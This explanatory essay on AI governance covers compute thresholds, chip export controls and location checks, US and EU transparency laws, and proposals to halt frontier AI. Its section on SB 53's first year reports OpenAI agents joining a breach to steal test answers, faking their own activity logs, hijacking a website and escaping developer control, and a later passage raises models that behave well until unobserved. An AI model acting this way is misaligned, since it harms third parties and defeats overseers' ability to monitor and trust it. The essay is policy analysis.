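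A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to show otherwise. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

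US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. The government introduced controls on advanced chips in 2022 and later tightened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 officials began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. They approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

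The latest change is a rule that took effect two days after that announcement. The Commerce Department's export office says the rule is meant to keep companies from evading the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale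 of AI chips abroad* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips to do research or run models, but not to train a frontier model. The rule counts networked data centres as one, which stops a company from combining small clusters into a large one.

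The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so later disputes may affect what the rule means.

### Checking where a chip is

The main proposal for on-chip verification is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose site inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves. Congress is considering adding the bill to the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the chair of the Senate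 Banking Committee now supports a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, and that committee members want those bills in the same package.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by responding quickly to a server at a known location. The server sends a message, and a security module in the chip signs the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers within t seconds is at most 200,000t/2 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres and cannot be in China. Someone who interferes with the signal without having the chip's secret key can only delay it, which widens the area where the chip might be. An article in the Washington Examiner points out that an unusually wide area would look suspicious, and that the check need not send any other data about the user.

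The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's own representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could do the tracking. This is Foster's account, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to an earlier statement by Nvidia that tracking software is technically feasible. Together these make it hard to believe that location checks are impossible, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checks would hold up against smugglers who had a year to study them.

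Some supporters of the bill also criticize it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company could otherwise move its chips before the visit. Rehman also expects advanced AI to arrive before some of the bill's deadlines. Two people can want the same tracking system even if one of them thinks the bill will deliver it too late.

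### Support that splits by lever

Marsh, whose doubts about state-proof security came from the same post, is confident about only a few policies. Two of them concern chips.

Two measures would help countries check one another's compliance with a future agreement to slow down. One is a registry of advanced chips that lists where each chip is and who owns it. Marsh thinks the US could start one without anyone's cooperation, because intelligence agencies can find data centres that are large and run hot, and the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from domestic owners. The other is a package of equipment that would make a data centre *inference-only*, meaning it could run approved models but not train new ones. Companies earn their money by running models, so they would resist this much less than a plan to unplug their chips.

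The package does not exist yet. Marsh wants public money for designing it, trials at small data centres and eventually an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Someone can be confident that this research is worth funding and still have considerable doubts about whether the result will work.

Marsh is unsure about export controls, and opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. If advanced AI arrives soon and the US is racing China to build it, controls deny China a lot of computing power. But they make smuggling more profitable, and a registry would miss the smuggled chips. They also push China to make its own chips, which makes later controls less effective. Marsh finds controls on chip-making machines somewhat more promising because they slow that effort, though in the long run they may speed up China's production of the machines.

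Muehlhauser was similarly divided in 2023. His list of twelve goals included chip tracking and security features on chips. He deliberately left out hardware export controls, which he thought had pros and cons, though he allowed that they might be a necessary complement to the measures he recommended. For example, controls on chip-making machines help keep the world dependent on a single supply chain, and any later rule about chips would have to work through that chain.

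These two people take existential risk from AI seriously and wrote more than two years apart. Both favored measures that would give the government information about chips, and both were hesitant about keeping chips from China. The US government has done nearly the opposite. It has detailed export controls in force but no registry. Concern about catastrophe like theirs therefore cannot explain the controls, which stem more from rivalry with China. Johnson quotes the November rule, which aims to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

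### How a threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀/gᵗ after t years. The time it takes to fall from C₀ to C is

t = log(C₀/C) / log g.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train will take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10/log 3). A law that applies above 10²⁶ operations would cover the first model with that capability, but not one that matched it two years later with a tenth of the compute.

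| Basis | Improvement per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Training compute halves every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Price of a given benchmark score, 2026 | 13-fold | 0.9 years |

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Its uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026. It measures the fall in what users pay to reach a given score. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, so the training requirement has probably fallen more slowly. Even so, the figure suggests that a threshold could become ineffective in about one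 year instead of two.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the fullest case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a threshold set today will probably fail to pick out the dangerous models. Better data, more work after training and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, can all improve a model's abilities without much computing.

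One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Comparing the models by size exaggerates the problem a little, because Llama had about a twentieth as many weights but its developer trained it on over four times as much text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or part of a word, so Llama needed about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. A fivefold reduction in a year is still faster than the illustrative rate.

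Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), see them as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. What happens next depends on the test results. This is a good answer for new capabilities, because the companies with the most computing power also benefit from better methods. They will usually reach a dangerous capability first, with a model well above the threshold. The government then learns about the danger before smaller developers can reproduce the capability, and has perhaps a year or two to prepare.

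The answer works less well for anyone who wants to prevent a capability from spreading. A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, to 10²⁵ operations after 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after 4.2. But the 760 H200s that a Chinese company can now rent without special permission could complete 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks, and a rule at that level would apply to hundreds of ordinary companies and universities. Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the range of current models, combined with other measures of risk. This would avoid the growth in paperwork, but the thresholds would follow the frontier and stop covering older capabilities.

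Computing done after training does not count towards the threshold, but a developer can use it to get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or divide the work among copies. Astra's attack on the browser in OpenAI's test relied on such computing. Suppose that ten times as much computing at this stage makes up for a tenfold cut in training. After 2.1 years of threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations of training would then take only 10²⁴, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The extra computing would be expensive for a company that serves millions of users, but it could be manageable for an attacker, who may need only one success.

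A data centre restricted to inference can still contribute to AI development. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and then reinforcing what worked, and the attempts themselves are inference. A company could generate them at a data centre that complies with the rule and do the learning somewhere else. An approved model could also carry out AI research at the compliant data centre without training anything. A chip registry and export controls are less vulnerable to these workarounds because they count chips regardless of how they are used.

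### Surveillance and concentrated power

In *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, his Marginal Revolution reply to Muehlhauser, Tyler Cowen was more open to some of the ideas on Muehlhauser's list than his tone suggests. He could accept several of them if regulators applied them liberally, as they do when approving new iPhones. But he thought that requiring security features on chips would create "a complete surveillance society" for computer users, and he expected much of their activity to move underground.

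This objection deserves serious attention even from people who trust the present government, because later governments could use a system that locates and disables advanced chips for purposes nobody has thought of yet. The system would also inconvenience honest users, while smugglers would find ways around it. Cowen also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals. Jones's work on spending has since answered part of that complaint, but it does not show that tracking chips would reduce the risk.

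The draft Chip Security Act before Congress is narrower than the Muehlhauser proposal Cowen was criticising. That proposal could include monitoring what chips do and shutting them down remotely. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill excludes consumer hardware, so laptops and games consoles would not report their location. It also prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and puts off more invasive measures until after a feasibility study.

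That reply covers only this bill. Reuters reported that Foster, one of its sponsors, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and Newsroom America reported that he intends to propose a stricter law in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. His plans give some support to Cowen's suspicion about where tracking leads. Someone who wants only location checks would have to judge how likely the stricter law is to follow, which is a political forecast that has little to do with AI timelines.

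Supporters of open-source AI worry more about who would still have the chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that limits on developing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access to them. If AI is as powerful as the people calling for limits believe, that concentration is itself a grave danger, and the danger grows with the power they forecast. Howard would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development open.

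This objection is weak at today's thresholds because cost already excludes almost everyone. An H200 running at 40% of its rated speed takes about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A reporting duty for companies that can spend that much hardly changes who holds power, and it gives the public some information about them. But a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost only $1.4 million, so a threshold that fell along with training requirements would reach the developers Howard wants to protect. A licence would also give officials more power over those developers than a reporting duty would.

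Narayanan and Kapoor reject restriction for a more general reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so preventing their spread would require increasingly intrusive enforcement in every country. They argue that restriction would also make society more fragile, because if a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it, and people outside those companies get less practice at defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor favor building resilience instead, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread anyway.

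The erosion of thresholds is good evidence for the first part of their argument, but restriction can still give defenders time, as the restricted release of Claude Mythos did, and resilience takes time to build. The value of that time depends on the threat. Companies can repair a software flaw in weeks once they know about it, so a year's head start is very useful. Protecting a whole population against a new pathogen could take much longer, and one successful attack might be enough for a catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons therefore has more reason to favor restriction than someone who worries about hackers, even if both think disaster is equally likely.

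None of these arguments is a strong objection to a registry that covers only large data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to have more information about AI, and listing chips would not limit who can buy them. However, they have not endorsed such a registry, and Cowen or Howard might still oppose it as the first step towards licensing.

### Lost markets and Chinese chips

Chip makers object mainly to export controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales in China help pay for the next generation of American chips. They also keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's products. If those developers move to Huawei's chips, Huawei will eventually be able to sell the rest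 of the world a complete alternative. An early draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) included part of this aim, declaring that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the November rule. But the American government is no longer the only one limiting Nvidia's sales in China. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia cannot win back the Chinese market by lobbying Washington if the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

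People who think controls speed up China's self-sufficiency can read the same facts as confirming their view. In their account, the US cut off supply in 2022, China invested in its own industry, and by the time the US relented, China no longer wanted to depend on American chips. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had taken over the home market. This is evidence that China's chip makers are gaining customers, but not that controls are the main cause. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, and might have limited imports anyway once Huawei's products were good enough.

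Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

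This is fairly strong evidence that a shortage of chips limits how large a data centre China can build, and controls on chips and chip-making machines probably contribute to the shortage. It is weaker evidence about the two countries' total capacity, since it compares only two sites. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Smugglers have good reason to spread them over many sites, where a comparison of the largest data centres would miss them.

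The shortage is also hard to see in the quality of Chinese models. A site with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 has a 14-fold disadvantage. If computing alone determined what a developer could achieve, and training efficiency improved threefold a year, better methods would take log 14/log 3, or 2.4 years, to make up the difference. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Their developers must be using more chips than Horinger suggests, including smuggled and rented ones, or learning quickly from what American companies do. The November rule restricts renting, so if rented chips were important, the gap should grow over the next year or two. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond by training at home and running their models on chips abroad.

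Chip controls may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. A country with few chips can still train one excellent model, but it cannot run millions of copies. This limit matters a great deal to someone who, like Kokotajlo, expects AI systems to do most AI research, because the number of copies would help determine the pace of that research. To someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, the controls look more like an ordinary trade barrier.

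### When Washington and Beijing want the same thing

By late 2026 the Chinese government and American opponents of the H200 deal both wanted fewer of the chips to enter China. The Americans hoped that limiting China's computing power would hold back its AI, while Beijing expected that doing without American chips would strengthen China's industry. If they agreed about the effect, one side would presumably change its policy, so their agreement on policy looks like spurious unanimity.

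There is a way for both to be right, if fewer imports weaken Chinese AI for some years and strengthen it later. Whether controls then serve American aims depends on when the decisive advances come. Suppose that controls are worth 3 units to the US if those advances come within five years, while China is still short of chips, and cost it 1 unit if they come later. With s as the probability that they come within five years, the expected value is

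3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1,

which is positive only if s is above 25%. Kokotajlo, who expects full automation of AI research in 2027, would support controls on these invented numbers. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who saw only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 even if it arrives this century, would oppose them.

Some people don't think short timelines alone determine whether controls are a good idea. Marsh also considers how controls affect the chance of a deal between the US and China. Controls could push China to negotiate if it is the reluctant party, by making it expect to lose the race, but they could remove the US's reason to negotiate if the US is the reluctant one.

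Marsh is more enthusiastic about using export controls as a bargaining tool, by letting companies export chips with suitable verification mechanisms. Chip makers would regain some of their market, the US would know where the chips were, and China would have less need to make its own. But the plan requires Chinese buyers to accept chips that report to an American system, and they may refuse. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, relayed a complaint by China's internet regulator that Nvidia's H20, a chip sold in China, could reveal its location and be shut down remotely. The regulator called Nvidia in for questioning over suspected tracking alone, so a legal requirement for tracking could close the market that the exemption was meant to reopen.

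## Transparency laws for frontier developers

A chip registry would show who could train a frontier model, but outsiders would still depend on the company to learn what the model could do. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball jointly proposed making companies disclose more. Kokotajlo expects rapid and dangerous progress, while Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, is sceptical of AI regulation. They had just disagreed about SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it that September.

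### What Ball and Kokotajlo asked for

Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) contains their four proposals, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability, even in a model still under development. It would not have to explain how it got there, and it could report through a government institute that kept its name secret.
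- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its *safety cases*, the arguments that its models will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, with SB 1047's wording as the starting point.

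The two jointly argued that forecasters could not say whether AI's effect over the next decade would be like that of the word processor or that of a more intelligent species arriving. The leading companies had largely stopped publishing their best research, so the public might pass "clueless laws" or fail to pass ones it needed. Companies might also build world-changing systems in secret. A sceptic of regulation would naturally worry about bad laws, and someone who expects AI to take over AI research inside a company would naturally worry about secret systems.

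Their agreement is genuine because the disclosures are useful under either forecast. The disclosures give legislators less reason to regulate if progress is slow and provide warning if it is fast. Anthropic has similarly argued that because people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, disclosure would help policymakers decide whether to go further. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* endorsed transparency a year after Ball and Kokotajlo did.

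Ball and Kokotajlo also recommended transparency because it had a smaller downside than other regulation, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much either would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

### What legislators enacted

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

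| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers above the same revenue | Developers of models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety plans and transparency reports | Summaries where needed, with full versions for the EU's AI Office |
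| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the Act) |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

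According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 requires a company to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and then to follow its own framework. The bill sets no safety standard. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

That is close to Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal on safety cases, including the right to redact secrets. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees who work on safety risks, and legislators removed the protection for contractors. The law doesn't require companies to publish a model's training goals or to publicly announce new capabilities they find during development. Companies must give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

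This last gap matters most to someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast, because he expects the danger to develop before release. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly loses less by waiting for the report that comes with the product. In 2026, Kokotajlo's group discussed much more extensive disclosure in AI 2040, including who should have real-time access to data centres and who should see a company's algorithmic secrets.

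New York's law resembles California's more closely than its sponsors had planned. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The final version contains no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York can therefore add detail without passing another law.

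Revenue thresholds fit a view that Ball came to defend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, regardless of which models they build or how people use them.

The American fines are very small relative to the companies' revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the full duties, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. In Europe, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

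### Who supported the laws, and why

Encode, which campaigns on AI safety, and two other advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Labour groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none.

Forecasts do not explain this division well. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, although their chief executives had both given probabilities of catastrophe of roughly 10–25%. If these estimates determined positions on the bill, the two companies should have been on the same side, though a chief executive's estimate is not a company's policy.

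Commercial interest explains more, since most of the organised opposition came from business groups. Legislators responded by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the $100 million revenue threshold and cutting the $10 million maximum fine. Anthropic would have to comply too, so its support is some evidence of concern about safety. But Anthropic gave up little, because it had published a safety framework two years earlier and the law would make its rivals publish one too.

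Positions on these laws also depended on views about state and federal power. Opponents wanted one national set of rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. Opposing a state law did not have to mean thinking that AI was harmless. Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress from California who objected to SB 1047, told Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret objecting, and called for a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blamed for OpenAI's recent incident.

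In New York, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the bill's author, Alex Bores, as its first target. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI's decision to sign only one chapter is hard to explain by a forecast of catastrophe, since the chapters it rejected covered documentation and copyright.

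### The first year of SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI is "confident" that it complies and says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

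The law was useful here because it produced a public promise that outsiders could compare with what the company did. It also gives companies a reason to promise less next time. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, so embarrassment is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

Incident reporting did worse. During the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

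A company must report unauthorised access to its weights, or a loss of control, only if somebody is injured or dies. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but a risk counts as catastrophic only from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other incident it must report is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category requires no injury, and fake logs seem to fit it. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply.

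Days before the final vote, legislators had limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The EU code includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, and that description is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

A broader definition would not have been enough, however. The 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Reports to the state are also confidential, so the public might have learned nothing even if OpenAI had filed one. The California Legislature allowed officials to share reports with other parts of government but exempted them from public records requests, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will not name companies.

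People learned about the incidents in other ways. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. Reuters then revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

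California obtained the largest number through subpoenas in a legal investigation, after neither voluntary disclosure nor the new reporting system had produced it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the cases. The complaint relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53.

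Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it. That month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's position on regulation therefore moved closer to Anthropic's after a public failure, but there is no sign that the two companies' forecasts also moved closer.

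### Anthropic's federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic and the safety advocates who criticised the draft both wanted independent evaluations, a way for the government to stop a dangerous model, and national standards, but they disagreed about nearly every detail needed to make these legally binding.

The draft required outside evaluators to check companies' models but let the evaluators certify themselves. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock warning that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The payment rule does little to prevent this, because a company that dislikes a strict evaluator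 can hire another the next year. Licensing evaluators could set a minimum standard, but it would also give the government power over who may examine a company. The rival FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, includes licensing.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would give no special weight to the judgement of Commerce or the evaluators.

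The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In terms of the threshold rule, the judge had to count c but was not explicitly required to weigh it against pL. The objection is slightly overstated, because the judge would already have found an imminent risk of enormous harm. The imminence requirement is a greater obstacle to blocking a model, because people who fear a loss of control expect little warning.

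Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. A person's forecast and their trust in the government both matter here. Someone who fears both a dangerous model and a vindictive official has to decide whether it would be worse to leave a dangerous model running or to let an official halt a safe one.

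The third dispute was over *preemption*, where a federal law overrides state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, while leaving child safety laws alone. It would also have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Because the draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

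The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause. Safety advocates had already criticized an earlier draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the same draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

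Suppose a federal law is worth 3 units more than existing state laws but prevents a state from passing a stronger law worth 10 units more. If q is the probability that a state would otherwise pass the stronger law while the override lasts, the federal law's net value is 3 − 10q, which is positive only if q is below 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who want the same disclosures can disagree about a bill that requires them if they estimate q differently. Timelines matter too, because a three-year override looks much worse to someone who expects the decisive advances within those three years.

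Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the preemption wording and that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei now wants federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum states can exceed, mandatory audits, and evaluators with access similar to employees'.

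A federal minimum would address the advocates' main objection to preemption. But Cimino had also warned that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing any AI law that does not limit regulation, and a minimum would leave Anthropic with little to offer them.

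## Slowing or halting frontier AI development

Both federal bills would let companies keep training more capable models if they met certain conditions. Some people want governments to stop that training. A halt is far more burdensome than a test or a safety report, so the threshold probability for supporting one is higher, and differences between forecasts should matter more.

### The case for stopping

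In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can choose an AI system's goals precisely, because developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They expect a superintelligent system to end up with goals incompatible with human survival, and to win any conflict with humans. They argue that engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

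If that is right, testing and security are not enough. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to build a safe one, and a capable model might behave well until it no longer had to. Securing a model's weights helps prevent theft but does not stop the model itself from causing harm. In the threshold rule, these measures have a low r because they remove only a small share of the risk, however high the risk is.

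In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, this one proposes a specific action and sets conditions for ending it. But it doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or what would count as developing superintelligence, and someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away loses nothing by signing.

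A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much more specific. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips to check compliance and banned research leading towards superintelligence. The draft accepts that the US would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it considers racing worse. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving would probably readily agree that the stakes justify such sacrifices, since he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

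### Plans A to D

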